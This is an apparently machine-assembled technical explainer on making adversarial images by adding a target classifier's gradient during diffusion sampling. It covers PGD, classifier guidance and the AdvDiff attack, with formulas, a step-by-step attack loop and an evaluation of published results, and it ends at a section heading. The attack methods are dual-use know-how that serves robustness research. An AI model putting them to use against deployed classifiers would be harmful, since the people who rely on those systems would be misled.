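# Steering diffusion models with a classifier's gradient to produce adversarial images

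## Diffusion sampling, classifier guidance and unrestricted adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image that people label correctly but the classifier mislabels, usually because someone made the image to cause the error. Researchers make such images to measure how robust a classifier is.

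A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. In one family of attacks, the attacker intervenes during these steps to fool a classifier, called the target classifier. While the model generates a picture of a mushroom, for example, the attacker repeatedly shifts the unfinished picture in the direction that raises the target classifier's probability for some other class. This direction comes from a gradient, which holds one number per pixel value, the rate at which the classifier's output changes as that value changes. If the attack works, people see a mushroom and the classifier returns the other class. The class a person would assign to the picture is its true label, and the wrong class the attacker wants is the adversarial label.

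### Adversarial examples within a fixed distance

The older kind of adversarial example starts from an image $x$ that the classifier labels correctly. The attacker looks for a second image, within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, that people still label the same way but the classifier mislabels. The most common measure of distance is the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023), which proposes a diffusion attack, sets $\epsilon$ to 8/255 for the distance-bounded attacks in its comparisons, so no colour value can change by more than 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

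Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to search inside that limit. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives one iteration, which Madry and colleagues introduced, as

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\left(x^{k} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^k} J(\theta, x^{k}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the classifier's loss, which is large when its output is far from the correct label $y$, and $\theta$ are its weights. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by a small amount $\eta$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the allowed range. Repeating this from several random starting points finds far more errors than a single large step. In a targeted attack, the sign flips because the attacker lowers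 the loss for the adversarial label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) classes PGD as a white-box attack, meaning the attacker knows the classifier's structure and weights.

The distance limit keeps the change hard to see. It also ensures that, if the new image is close enough to the old one, the true label stays the same, so nobody needs to check it by eye. The limit also makes certified defences possible, which come with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the classifier's label for a given image. However, a real attacker has no reason to stay within the limit.

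### Adversarial examples without a distance limit

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that looks realistic to people and for which the classifier's label $f(x)$ differs from the human label $o(x)$. The realism condition rules out the patterns of static that some classifiers confidently assign to a class. In their example, instead of putting stickers on an existing stop sign, an attacker could manufacture a new one with a different font or size that drivers still recognise but a classifier does not. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025), which presents a diffusion attack, calls the same kind of image "unconstrained". It also identifies natural adversarial samples, which are ordinary photographs that a classifier happens to get wrong, such as a shark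 lying on sand when the classifier has come to rely on the sea.

Song and colleagues made their images with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN's generator turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an image in one pass, after training against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. Their version, AC-GAN, also takes a class label $y$ and comes with an auxiliary classifier $c$. To attack a target classifier, they left the generator $g$ alone and searched over $z$ for an image that minimised

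$$-\log f(y_a \mid g(z,y)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\} \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(y \mid g(z,y))$$

The term with $f$ falls as the target classifier's probability for the adversarial label $y_a$ rises. The sum penalises $z$ for moving away from its random starting point $z^0$, because without it the search might end at the same image every time. The term with $c$ is meant to preserve the true label by favouring images that the auxiliary classifier still recognises as class $y$, on the hypothesis that its errors are largely unrelated to the target's.

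Because there was no original image to compare against, Song and colleagues had five paid workers label each image and took the majority vote. Workers could choose "N/A" if an image belonged to no class. On ordinary handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, these votes matched the known labels 99.6% of the time. Song and colleagues then generated 1,000 images per digit against each of two classifiers with certified defences. Every image fooled its classifier by construction, and the voters assigned the intended digit to 86.6% of the images in one case and 88.8% in the other. For a perturbation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the certificates cap the success of distance-bounded attacks at 35.0% and 5.8%. The certificates still hold, because they don't cover attacks without a distance bound.

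When annotators saw a generated digit next to a real one, they picked out the generated one 76.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. PGD needed a perturbation limit of 0.31 to match the attack's success against the same classifier, and annotators picked out those images 92.9% of the time.

Results for the digit 1 were worse than the averages, with voters confirming the intended class for only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images. Roughly half of the images counted as successful attacks no longer clearly showed a 1, so the classifier had often made no error.

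Attack success rate is the share of generated images that the classifier gets wrong or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the adversarial label. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put it first among the five evaluation criteria in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, their survey of fifty papers. In practice, a script computes the rate by comparing the classifier's output with the label that the tester requested from the generator. If the label has flipped, meaning that the picture now shows the adversarial class, the script still records a success even though the classifier is right. Song and colleagues' percentages are stricter because they count only images that people confirmed.

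Dai and colleagues explain why GANs are prone to flips. The generator is trained only on vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, but the attack moves $z$ along the classifier's gradient to regions that training never covered. The vector also has few dimensions compared with the image, so a small change in $z$ can redraw the whole picture. The easiest way to make a classifier output "7" may then be to draw a 7. They were arguing for a rival method, but their explanation is plausible and fits the figures for the digit 1, although some of those failed votes may reflect illegible images instead of flipped ones. A diffusion model instead lets the attacker make hundreds of small corrections to the image itself.

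### How a diffusion model makes an image

Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe two processes that run in opposite directions. A fixed forward process gradually corrupts images into noise, and the model has to run the other way through the same intermediate distributions. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the version that most later work builds on, known as DDPM. Its forward process shrinks the image slightly at each step $t$ and adds Gaussian noise of variance $\beta_t$. They used 1,000 steps, with $\beta_t$ rising in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02. Sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, so one formula jumps from the clean image $x_0$ to any step:

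$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \alpha_t = 1-\beta_t, \quad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_i$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. On this schedule the clean image has a weight of about 0.28 at step 500, against 0.96 for the noise. At step 1,000 its weight is about 0.006, and practically nothing of it remains.

Training consists of noising real images in this way and teaching a network $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ to predict the noise, with squared error as the loss. Once the network can do that, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the finished picture at any step, the predicted clean image:

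$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Ho and colleagues tracked this estimate through the sampling process and found that large-scale features appeared first and details last. Collins and colleagues note that a direct estimate is typically worse than an image sampled step by step, although stopping at the first estimate would save 999 steps.

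A denoising step goes from $x_t$ to the slightly cleaner $x_{t-1}$ by drawing from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_\theta$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t z, \qquad \mu_\theta(x_t,t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)$$

The mean is the current image minus a small part of its predicted noise, with the result rescaled. The term $\sigma_t z$ adds fresh random noise at every step except the last. Ho and colleagues tried $\sigma_t^2 = \beta_t$ and a smaller value, $\beta_t(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$, and got similar results.

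The same network also supplies the score, which is the gradient of the log density of noisy images, $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$. It points from the current noisy image toward more probable ones, and up to a factor it is the predicted noise with its sign reversed:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) \approx -\frac{\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

All the guidance methods below rest on this identity. If denoising already follows one gradient, a second gradient can simply join it.

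### DDPM and DDIM sampling

DDPM needs many steps, and its fresh noise makes each run different. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that one trained network supports a whole family of samplers:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t z$$

Each step predicts the clean image, then adds noise back to the level appropriate for step $t-1$. With the smaller of the two variances above, this is DDPM. With $\sigma_t = 0$ it is DDIM, which draws no random numbers after the start, so the initial noise $x_T$ fixes the image completely. That is convenient for a tester, who can run the same starting noise with and without an attack and compare the two pictures. (Anyone who copies formulas from the paper should know that its $\alpha_t$ is what DDPM writes as $\bar\alpha_t$.)

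DDIM can also skip most of the steps. Comparing samplers takes a measure of image quality, and the usual one is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It passes two sets of images through Inception-V3, a standard image classifier, takes the internal features, and computes the mean $m$ and covariance matrix $C$ of the features in each set:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

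A lower value means the two sets are more alike. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs, DDIM scored 13.36 with 10 steps and DDPM scored 41.07. With 100 steps, they scored 4.16 and 5.78 respectively. At the full 1,000 steps, a DDPM variant with larger noise scored best, at 3.17.

FID scores a set of images and can't rate a single one. The score also depends on the reference set. Ho and colleagues got their 3.17 on CIFAR-10 by comparing with the training images, and the same model scored 5.24 against the test images. So FID values from two papers are comparable only if both used the same reference set and, ideally, the same code.

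### Classifier guidance

The sampler so far produces some image or other. To get an image of class $y$, it has to follow the gradient of $\log p(x_t \mid y)$, and Bayes' rule splits that into two parts. Since $p(x_t \mid y) = p(x_t)\,p(y \mid x_t)/p(y)$, and $p(y)$ does not depend on the image,

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t}\log p(y \mid x_t)$$

The diffusion model provides the score, and a classifier provides the rest. This is classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, developed into a practical method. (The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) calls the classifier's term the "adversarial gradient" even when nobody is attacking anything, which can mislead a reader who comes from security.)

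For DDPM, the guided step should draw $x_{t-1}$ with probability proportional to $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,p_\phi(y\mid x_{t-1})$, where $p_\phi$ is the classifier. The diffusion part is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Dhariwal and Nichol replace the logarithm of the classifier part with a straight-line approximation around $\mu$, with slope $g$. Completing the square then gives

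$$-\tfrac12(x_{t-1}-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x_{t-1}-\mu) + (x_{t-1}-\mu)^\top g = -\tfrac12(x_{t-1}-\mu-\Sigma g)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x_{t-1}-\mu-\Sigma g) + \text{const.}$$

The result is the same Gaussian with its mean moved by $\Sigma g$. With a factor $s$ for the strength, the guided step is

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t),\; \Sigma\right)$$

The linear approximation is good when $\Sigma$ is small, which happens when there are many steps. The derivation takes the gradient at $\mu$ and the published algorithm takes it at $x_t$, but with many steps this makes little difference.

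Dai and colleagues omit the factor $\Sigma$ when they restate the rule as background, though they keep it in their own attack. With $\sigma_t^2=\beta_t$ on the DDPM schedule, the variance differs by a factor of 200 between the first and last steps, so omitting it changes which steps the classifier's gradient shifts most.

DDIM has no random step whose mean could move, so there the gradient goes into the predicted noise:

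$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t)$$

Dhariwal and Nichol's algorithm for this case lists $s$ as an input but never uses it, so the formula above adds it.

Bayes' rule corresponds to $s=1$, which was too weak for a diffusion model without class labels. The classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the desired class, but on inspection they did not show it. Larger values of $s$ raised the probability to nearly 100% and produced the right objects. Increasing $s$ amounts to using $p_\phi(y\mid x_t)^s$, which concentrates on images that the classifier assigns a high probability of belonging to the class. This also makes the images less varied, as shown by the results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Precision here is the share of generated images that fall among the real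 ones in feature space, and recall is the share of real images that fall among the generated ones.

| Diffusion model | Guidance strength $s$ | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without class labels | none | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without class labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without class labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With class labels | none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
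| With class labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With class labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Classifier guidance depends on a classifier that Dhariwal and Nichol trained for the purpose. They trained it on images with the same distribution of noise as the diffusion model's training images, and gave it the step number $t$ as a further input. This was necessary because $x_t$ is mostly noise for much of the run, and a classifier trained only on clean photographs has no useful output for such an image. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) conclude that a ready-made classifier generally cannot be used.

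They also point out that following a classifier's gradient is how people make adversarial examples, so guidance might improve FID partly by fooling classifiers of the kind that FID relies on. Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the guidance strength tenfold without producing adversarial examples, which suggests that their classifier, trained on noisy images, gave a meaningful gradient. Still, their images at $s=1$ were close to adversarial examples, because the classifier gave the intended classes a probability of about 50% even though the images didn't look like those classes.

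### Classifier-free guidance

Ho and Salimans' answer was to drop the classifier. They train one network on images with labels and, for a random fraction of the training examples, replace the label with a blank. The network can then predict noise both with the label and without it, and sampling exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\varepsilon = (1+w)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y) - w\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

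With $w=0$ this is an ordinary class-conditional model, and larger values push samples harder toward the class. By Bayes' rule, the ratio $p(x_t\mid y)/p(x_t)$ is proportional to $p(y\mid x_t)$, so the difference between the two predictions stands in for a classifier's gradient. The match is only approximate, because the difference between two network outputs need not be the gradient of any actual classifier. Ho and Salimans consider this an advantage, because a step in that direction is not a gradient attack on an image classifier. They obtained much the same trade-off between quality and variety as classifier guidance, so fooling classifiers cannot fully explain guidance's good scores.

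Papers use different conventions for the guidance weight. Many write the rule as $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + w\,(\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t))$, where $w=1$ gives the ordinary conditional model, so a weight of 3 in this form is equivalent to a weight of 2 in Ho and Salimans' formula. Dai and colleagues use one convention in their background section and the other in their algorithm.

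### From guidance to attack

An adversarial attack adds a second gradient to this process. The diffusion model receives the true label, such as "mushroom", and steers toward it, usually by classifier-free guidance, while the attacker adds the gradient of the target classifier's log probability for the adversarial label, as in AdvDiff. Neither network needs retraining, so Alotaibi and Ahmed categorize such attacks under frozen diffusion models with score or classifier guidance. Collins and colleagues state that adding the two gradients assumes the true and adversarial labels are independent given the noisy image. This assumption would be odd for a single model, since a picture of a mushroom is seldom also a picture of something else. The sum makes sense only because two different models supply the probabilities and the attack searches for images on which they disagree. Dhariwal and Nichol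 built their classifier for noisy images, whereas the target classifier is typically an off-the-shelf model that has never processed one.

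## Adding the target classifier's gradient at each denoising step

The simplest version of the attack is AdvDiff, which Dai and colleagues presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024. It adds one line to ordinary sampling for adversarial guidance, which is classifier guidance that uses the target classifier's gradient to steer sampling toward the adversarial label.

### The inner loop

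An attacker needs a diffusion model that accepts class labels, the target classifier with its weights, a true label $y$ and an adversarial label $y_a$. Sampling starts from random noise $x_T$, and each denoising step has four parts:

1. Run the diffusion network on $x_t$ twice, with the label $y$ and without it, and combine the two noise predictions by classifier-free guidance into a single prediction, $\tilde\varepsilon$.
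2. Take an ordinary denoising step with $\tilde\varepsilon$, which gives $x_{t-1} = \mu(x_t,y) + \sigma_t z$.
3. Pass $x_{t-1}$ to the target classifier and compute the gradient of $\log p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1})$ with respect to the image.
4. Shift the image along that gradient.

The shift in part 4 is

$$x_{t-1}^{*} = x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_{t-1}}\log p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1})$$

where $p_f$ is the probability that the target classifier assigns and $s$ is the guidance strength. The next step starts from the shifted image $x_{t-1}^{*}$, although the printed algorithm leaves that implicit. Suppose $y$ is "mushroom" and $y_a$ is "umbrella". Parts 1 and 2 pull the picture toward mushrooms, and part 4 moves it slightly in whatever direction makes the classifier more inclined to answer "umbrella".

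The logarithm matters because the classifier may give "umbrella" a probability of one in a million early on, and the gradient of that probability would then be a million times smaller than the gradient of its logarithm.

The attacker runs the classifier on the finished image and keeps the image if the classifier labels it $y_a$. Dai and colleagues also repeat the run several times, each time revising the starting noise with a gradient from the finished image. Each guided step adds one forward and one backward pass through the classifier.

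### Deriving the shift

At each step the attacker wants an $x_{t-1}$ that is a plausible next image for the true label and that the classifier is also likely to give the adversarial label. Dai, Liang and Xiao, in *Supplementary Materials for AdvDiff*, express this with Bayes' rule. With the true label written out, the distribution to draw from is

$$p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, y, y_a) \;\propto\; p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, y)\; p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1})$$

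The first factor is the diffusion model's Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ for every pixel value. The remaining algebra is the same as Dhariwal and Nichol's for classifier guidance. A first-order Taylor expansion around $\mu$ approximates the logarithm of the second factor as a linear function of $x$, using the gradient $g$ of $\log p_f(y_a\mid x)$ at $x=\mu$. Completing the square then moves the Gaussian's mean from $\mu$ to $\mu + s\,\sigma_t^2 g$.

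Only the classifier and the label are different, but that substitution makes the approximations harder to defend.

**A small step and a smooth classifier.** The Taylor expansion is accurate if $\log p_f$ is close to a straight line over the distance that one step covers. Dhariwal and Nichol state the condition as low curvature compared with the inverse of the step's variance. The effect of curvature is easy to work out. If the second derivative of $\log p_f$ in some direction is $h$, keeping the quadratic term changes the shift in that direction from $s\sigma_t^2 g$ to

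$$\frac{s\,\sigma_t^2\, g}{1 - s\,\sigma_t^2\, h}$$

So the approximation is good when $s\sigma_t^2|h|$ is much less than 1. If a tester multiplies the strength by ten, keeping the approximation as accurate requires a classifier with a tenth of the curvature or steps with a tenth of the variance. A target classifier is unlikely to be very smooth, since small adversarial perturbations exist because its output can change sharply over a very short distance.

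**The gradient at the sampled point.** The derivation needs the gradient at the mean $\mu$, but the algorithm takes it at $x_{t-1}$, after the sampler has added its random noise. Dai and colleagues justify this by saying that the two points should be close in any stable sampling run. They are close in any single pixel value, where they typically differ by $\sigma_t$, but over all 196,608 values of a 256 by 256 colour image the distance between them is about $443\,\sigma_t$. To first order, the effect of the noise on the shift averages out over many draws, though in any one run the shift depends partly on the noise drawn. Using $x_{t-1}$ is more practical because the attacker can add the shift after any sampler's step without having to get $\mu$ from inside the sampler.

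**Independent labels.** Bayes' rule requires $p(y_a\mid x_{t-1}, x_t, y)$ for the second factor, but the attack uses $p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1})$. Dropping $x_t$ is fine because, as Dhariwal and Nichol prove, the noisier image carries no further information about the label once the cleaner one is known. Dropping $y$ is the independence assumption that Collins and colleagues point out, and its error depends on the step. Halfway through a run, a blurred dome on a stalk might become a mushroom or an umbrella. Knowing that $y$ is "mushroom" should lower the estimated chance that the classifier will call the finished picture an umbrella, but the attack ignores this. Near the end, knowing $y$ adds very little because the picture is almost complete and the classifier's answer depends on what is already there.

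### A one-dimensional example

If a denoising step has standard deviation 0.1 and the gradient for a single pixel value is 4, the variance is 0.01 and strength 1 shifts the value by $0.01 \times 1 \times 4 = 0.04$. That is 0.4 standard deviations, usually less than the sampler's own noise. Strength 10 shifts the value by 0.4, or four standard deviations. An unguided step lands that far from its mean about once in 16,000 draws.

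The last column below shows what the shift would be if the classifier's log probability also had a second derivative of $-50$, an arbitrary value that makes the effect visible.

| Guidance strength | Shift | Shift in standard deviations | Shift with the curvature included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.067 |

At strength 1 the update overshoots by half, and at strength 10 it overshoots sixfold. Whatever the curvature, the linear approximation must fail at some point because a probability can't exceed 100%. Under that approximation, a shift of 0.4 along a gradient of 4 raises the log probability by 1.6, which multiplies the probability by about 5. If the classifier already gave the adversarial label a probability of 30%, the result would be about 150%.

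A strength of 1 can be enough to fool the classifier because the gradient tends to point in similar directions from one step to the next, so its shifts accumulate. Over 20 steps like this one, shifts of 0.04 would add up to 0.8, while the random noise would add up to only about 0.45 because positive and negative draws partly cancel. The real total shift is smaller than 0.8 because the diffusion network removes some of it as noise.

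The variance factor also makes the attack's shifts smaller toward the end of the run. Measured in standard deviations, each shift is $s\,\sigma_t\,g$. With strength 1 and a gradient of 4, reducing the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the shift from 0.4 to 0.04 standard deviations.

### The DDIM form

DDIM draws no noise after the start, so $\sigma_t = 0$. Anyone who switches an AdvDiff script to a DDIM sampler and keeps the update above will multiply the gradient by zero and generate perfectly ordinary images. The gradient has to go into the noise prediction instead, as it does in classifier guidance:

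$$\hat\varepsilon = \tilde\varepsilon - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p_f(y_a\mid x_t)$$

Here the classifier's input is $x_t$, the image before the step, while in the DDPM form it is the image after the step. The printed DDIM algorithm omits $s$, as Dhariwal and Nichol's does.

Substituting $\hat\varepsilon$ into the DDIM step shows how far the image actually moves. The result is the usual DDIM image plus $s\,C_t$ times the gradient, where

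$$C_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t} - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\right)$$

and $t-1$ stands for the next step that the sampler visits. On the DDPM noise schedule, with the sampler visiting 200 of the 1,000 steps, $C_t$ is about 0.025 between steps 500 and 495 and about 0.0007 between steps 10 and 5. Five DDPM steps around the middle of the schedule would add about 0.05 times the gradient, so the same strength is roughly half as strong there under DDIM.

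Dai and colleagues also say that the guidance strength can replace this coefficient, but that makes it a different attack. With a fixed coefficient, the gradient is multiplied by the same amount at the middle and late steps, whereas the formula above gives the late steps about a thirty-fourth of the middle steps' multiple. A strength copied from one implementation is therefore meaningless in another until someone checks which form each uses.

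### The untargeted version

An attacker who doesn't care which wrong answer the classifier gives can push away from the true label instead of toward a chosen one:

$$x_{t-1}^{*} = x_{t-1} - s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_{t-1}}\log p_f(y\mid x_{t-1})$$

The two versions behave differently as the attack proceeds because of how a classifier computes probabilities. It gives each class a raw score, then turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. The derivative of $\log p_f(y_a\mid x)$ with respect to the score of class $y_a$ is $1 - p_f(y_a\mid x)$. In the targeted attack, this derivative is close to 1 while the classifier gives the adversarial label almost no probability, and it shrinks toward 0 as the attack succeeds, so the attack slows down by itself.

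The untargeted attack does the reverse. Its corresponding derivative has size $1 - p_f(y\mid x)$, which is only 0.01 when the classifier gives "mushroom" a probability of 99%. The derivative grows as that probability falls, and it stays near 1 even after the classifier assigns nearly all the probability to a wrong class, because $\log p_f(y\mid x)$ can fall without limit. The untargeted gradient also directly opposes the classifier-free step, which moves the image toward $y$ at the same time.

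Dai and colleagues found the targeted version more effective and made it their main method. The two versions had nearly the same success rate against ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, at 99.8% for the targeted version and 99.5% for the untargeted one. But the untargeted version had a worse FID, at 22.8 compared with 16.2. They attribute this to descending the true label's probability, which doesn't follow the normal diffusion process. That is consistent with the account above. Part of the rise could also come from errors by Inception-V3, the classifier FID relies on, and not from anything a person would notice, since the untargeted images fool unfamiliar classifiers more often.

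### Raw gradients and sign-based steps

Other diffusion attacks take their sign-based step from PGD. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) calls the single-step version the fast gradient sign method and describes PGD as its repeated application. Targeted attacks usually use the cross-entropy loss for the adversarial label, $-\log p_f(y_a\mid x)$. AdvDiff and targeted PGD therefore compute the same gradient, apart from its sign, but use it differently.

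Suppose the gradient is 4 for one pixel value and 0.04 for another. AdvDiff's update, with the variance of 0.01 and strength 1 from before, moves the first by 0.04 and the second by 0.0004. A sign-based step of size 0.04 moves both by 0.04. In a real image, many values have little influence on the classifier, but a sign-based step still changes them all by the full amount, including those in an empty background.

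Taking the sign of the gradient makes sense for PGD because PGD limits the largest change to any one pixel value. Each value can change by the full limit regardless of the others, and to first order the best attack changes them all by that much, each in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Without such a limit, this reason for taking the sign no longer applies.

Dai and colleagues argue that sign-based steps also work poorly with diffusion. Denoising removes noise-like patterns, so an attacker has to add larger ones for any to survive, which lowers image quality. In their example, a picture of a mushroom, AdvDiff's changes lie mainly along the mushroom's outline. Of two rival attacks, AdvDiffuser, which uses PGD-style steps, alters the mushroom's texture, and DiffAttack spreads changes over the whole image.

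The argument is reasonable, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sign function. AdvDiffuser also differs from AdvDiff in applying its changes to the predicted clean image and using a mask to protect the important regions. A fairer test would change only the step rule. Dai and colleagues suggest putting their gradient into AdvDiffuser, which would come close.

Raw gradients can vary enormously in length between classifiers, images and steps. *DPAC* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) removes this variation by dividing each gradient by its length, so that the strength alone sets how far the image moves. This keeps the relative sizes of the pixel changes, which the sign function discards. But it also turns even a very short gradient into a full-sized step, so the targeted attack no longer slows down once the classifier has been fooled. With raw gradients the steps do shrink at that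 point, but the strength has to be tuned again for each classifier. Very high strengths produce visibly damaged images.

### Success against classifiers whose weights the attacker has

Dai and colleagues tested AdvDiff on MNIST and ImageNet. For MNIST they used DDPM sampling with 500 steps and a strength of 0.5. Plain DDPM did poorly on ImageNet, so they used a latent diffusion model with 200 DDIM steps and a strength of 0.7. This kind of model denoises a compressed version of the image, then decodes it into pixels. They averaged the results over five runs.

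On MNIST, AdvDiff fooled LeNet-5, a small early neural network, with 94.2% of its images, and ResNet-18 with 92.1%. Song and colleagues' GAN attack scored 88.5% and 85.6%. Plain PGD beat both, at 99.8% and 99.3%. An undefended classifier is easy to fool with small changes to an image, so a high score here is a weak reason to choose a diffusion attack.

On ImageNet the main target was ResNet-50. In the table, "FID before attack" refers to images from the same generator with no attack.

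| Attack | Success rate | FID | FID before attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | 99.8% | 16.2 | 12.3 | 9.2 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5% | 22.8 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| AdvDiffuser | 95.4% | 26.8 | 12.3 | 38.6 |
| DiffAttack | 92.8% | 20.5 | 12.3 | 28.2 |
| GAN attack with BigGAN | 96.8% | 25.4 | 19.3 | 11.2 |
| GAN attack with SAGAN | 99.3% | 52.8 | 41.9 | 10.4 |
| AutoAttack | 95.1% | 26.5 | 12.3 | 0.5 |

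AutoAttack is a standard collection of distance-bounded attacks. Dai and colleagues applied it and DiffAttack to images from the latent diffusion model, so that AutoAttack and all the diffusion-based methods would start from the same kind of image. AdvDiff's success rate was 99.9% against WideResNet-50-2, a wider relative of ResNet-50.

AdvDiff has the best success rate and the lowest FID in the table, and it takes about a quarter of AdvDiffuser's time. Much of its FID advantage over the GAN attacks comes from its generator, though. AdvDiff raised its generator's FID from 12.3 to 16.2 and the BigGAN attack raised its own from 19.3 to 25.4, both increases of about a third. The two attacks differ more in precision, which fell from 0.94 to 0.90 under AdvDiff and from 0.95 to 0.81 under the BigGAN attack, so many more of the GAN's images left the region that real photographs occupy.

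The AdvDiffuser row deserves less trust than the others. Most of the competing diffusion attacks had no official code, and the AdvDiffuser figures come from Dai and colleagues' re-implementation. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that the original achieved nearly 100% success against leading classifiers on RobustBench, a ranking of models built to resist attacks. The re-implementation reached only 95.4% against an ordinary ResNet-50, which should be an easier target. The settings differ, but the result suggests that the re-implementation was weaker than the original.

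Dai and colleagues also ran two variants of the attack that won a 2021 competition in unrestricted attacks. The variants matched AdvDiff's success rate, at 99.8% and 99.9%, but had far worse FIDs of 50.4 and 70.6. Dai and colleagues concede that the comparison may be unfair, since the winning attack does not generate its images from scratch.

The 99.8% figure is somewhat ambiguous. Dai and colleagues say they score the classifier's top answer "under untargeted attack settings", so any wrong label counts as a success, even though the gradient points toward one particular label. Such a score includes images that ResNet-50 would have mislabelled anyway. A tester can count these by generating images from the same starting noise with the strength set to zero.

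Lee and colleagues provide a stricter check, because they counted only images that received the adversarial label. They re-implemented AdvDiff's guidance as the baseline for their own method, with a latent diffusion model, 200 DDIM steps and ResNet-50 as the target, and generated 1,300 images from the first 100 ImageNet classes. At a strength of 0.5, 97.1% of the images received the adversarial label, and at every strength from 1 to 10 all of them did. (Their FIDs, which start at about 35, aren't comparable with Dai and colleagues' 16.2, since 1,300 images are too few for a reliable absolute value.)

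The adversarial label was always the next class in ImageNet's list, which makes the task easier than it sounds because neighbouring classes are often closely related. For instance, hammerhead comes straight after tiger shark, and getting the classifier to mistake one shark for another is easier than getting it to mistake a mushroom for an umbrella.

Lee and colleagues' baseline also seems to scale the gradient differently from AdvDiff. They describe it as using the raw gradient, but the "energy" they report for each setting, which is half the sum of the squared sizes of the shifts, is exactly 40 times the square of the strength. It is 10, 40, 160, 1,000 and 4,000 at strengths of 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10. This is surprising because raw gradients would normally change in length as a stronger attack changes the images. The baseline may have rescaled the gradients to a fixed length, and it also had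 no variance factor. Its strengths therefore can't be carried over to the update that Dai and colleagues published.

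## Choosing the generator and fixing the true label

Adversarial guidance controls only the target classifier's output. Without a separate constraint on the picture's content, the easiest way to get the output "umbrella" is to generate a picture of an umbrella. A tester can fix the true label with a class-conditional diffusion model, which takes the label as an input, or with a reference image that the attack keeps partly intact. Some attacks use both.

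### Class-conditional and unconditional generators

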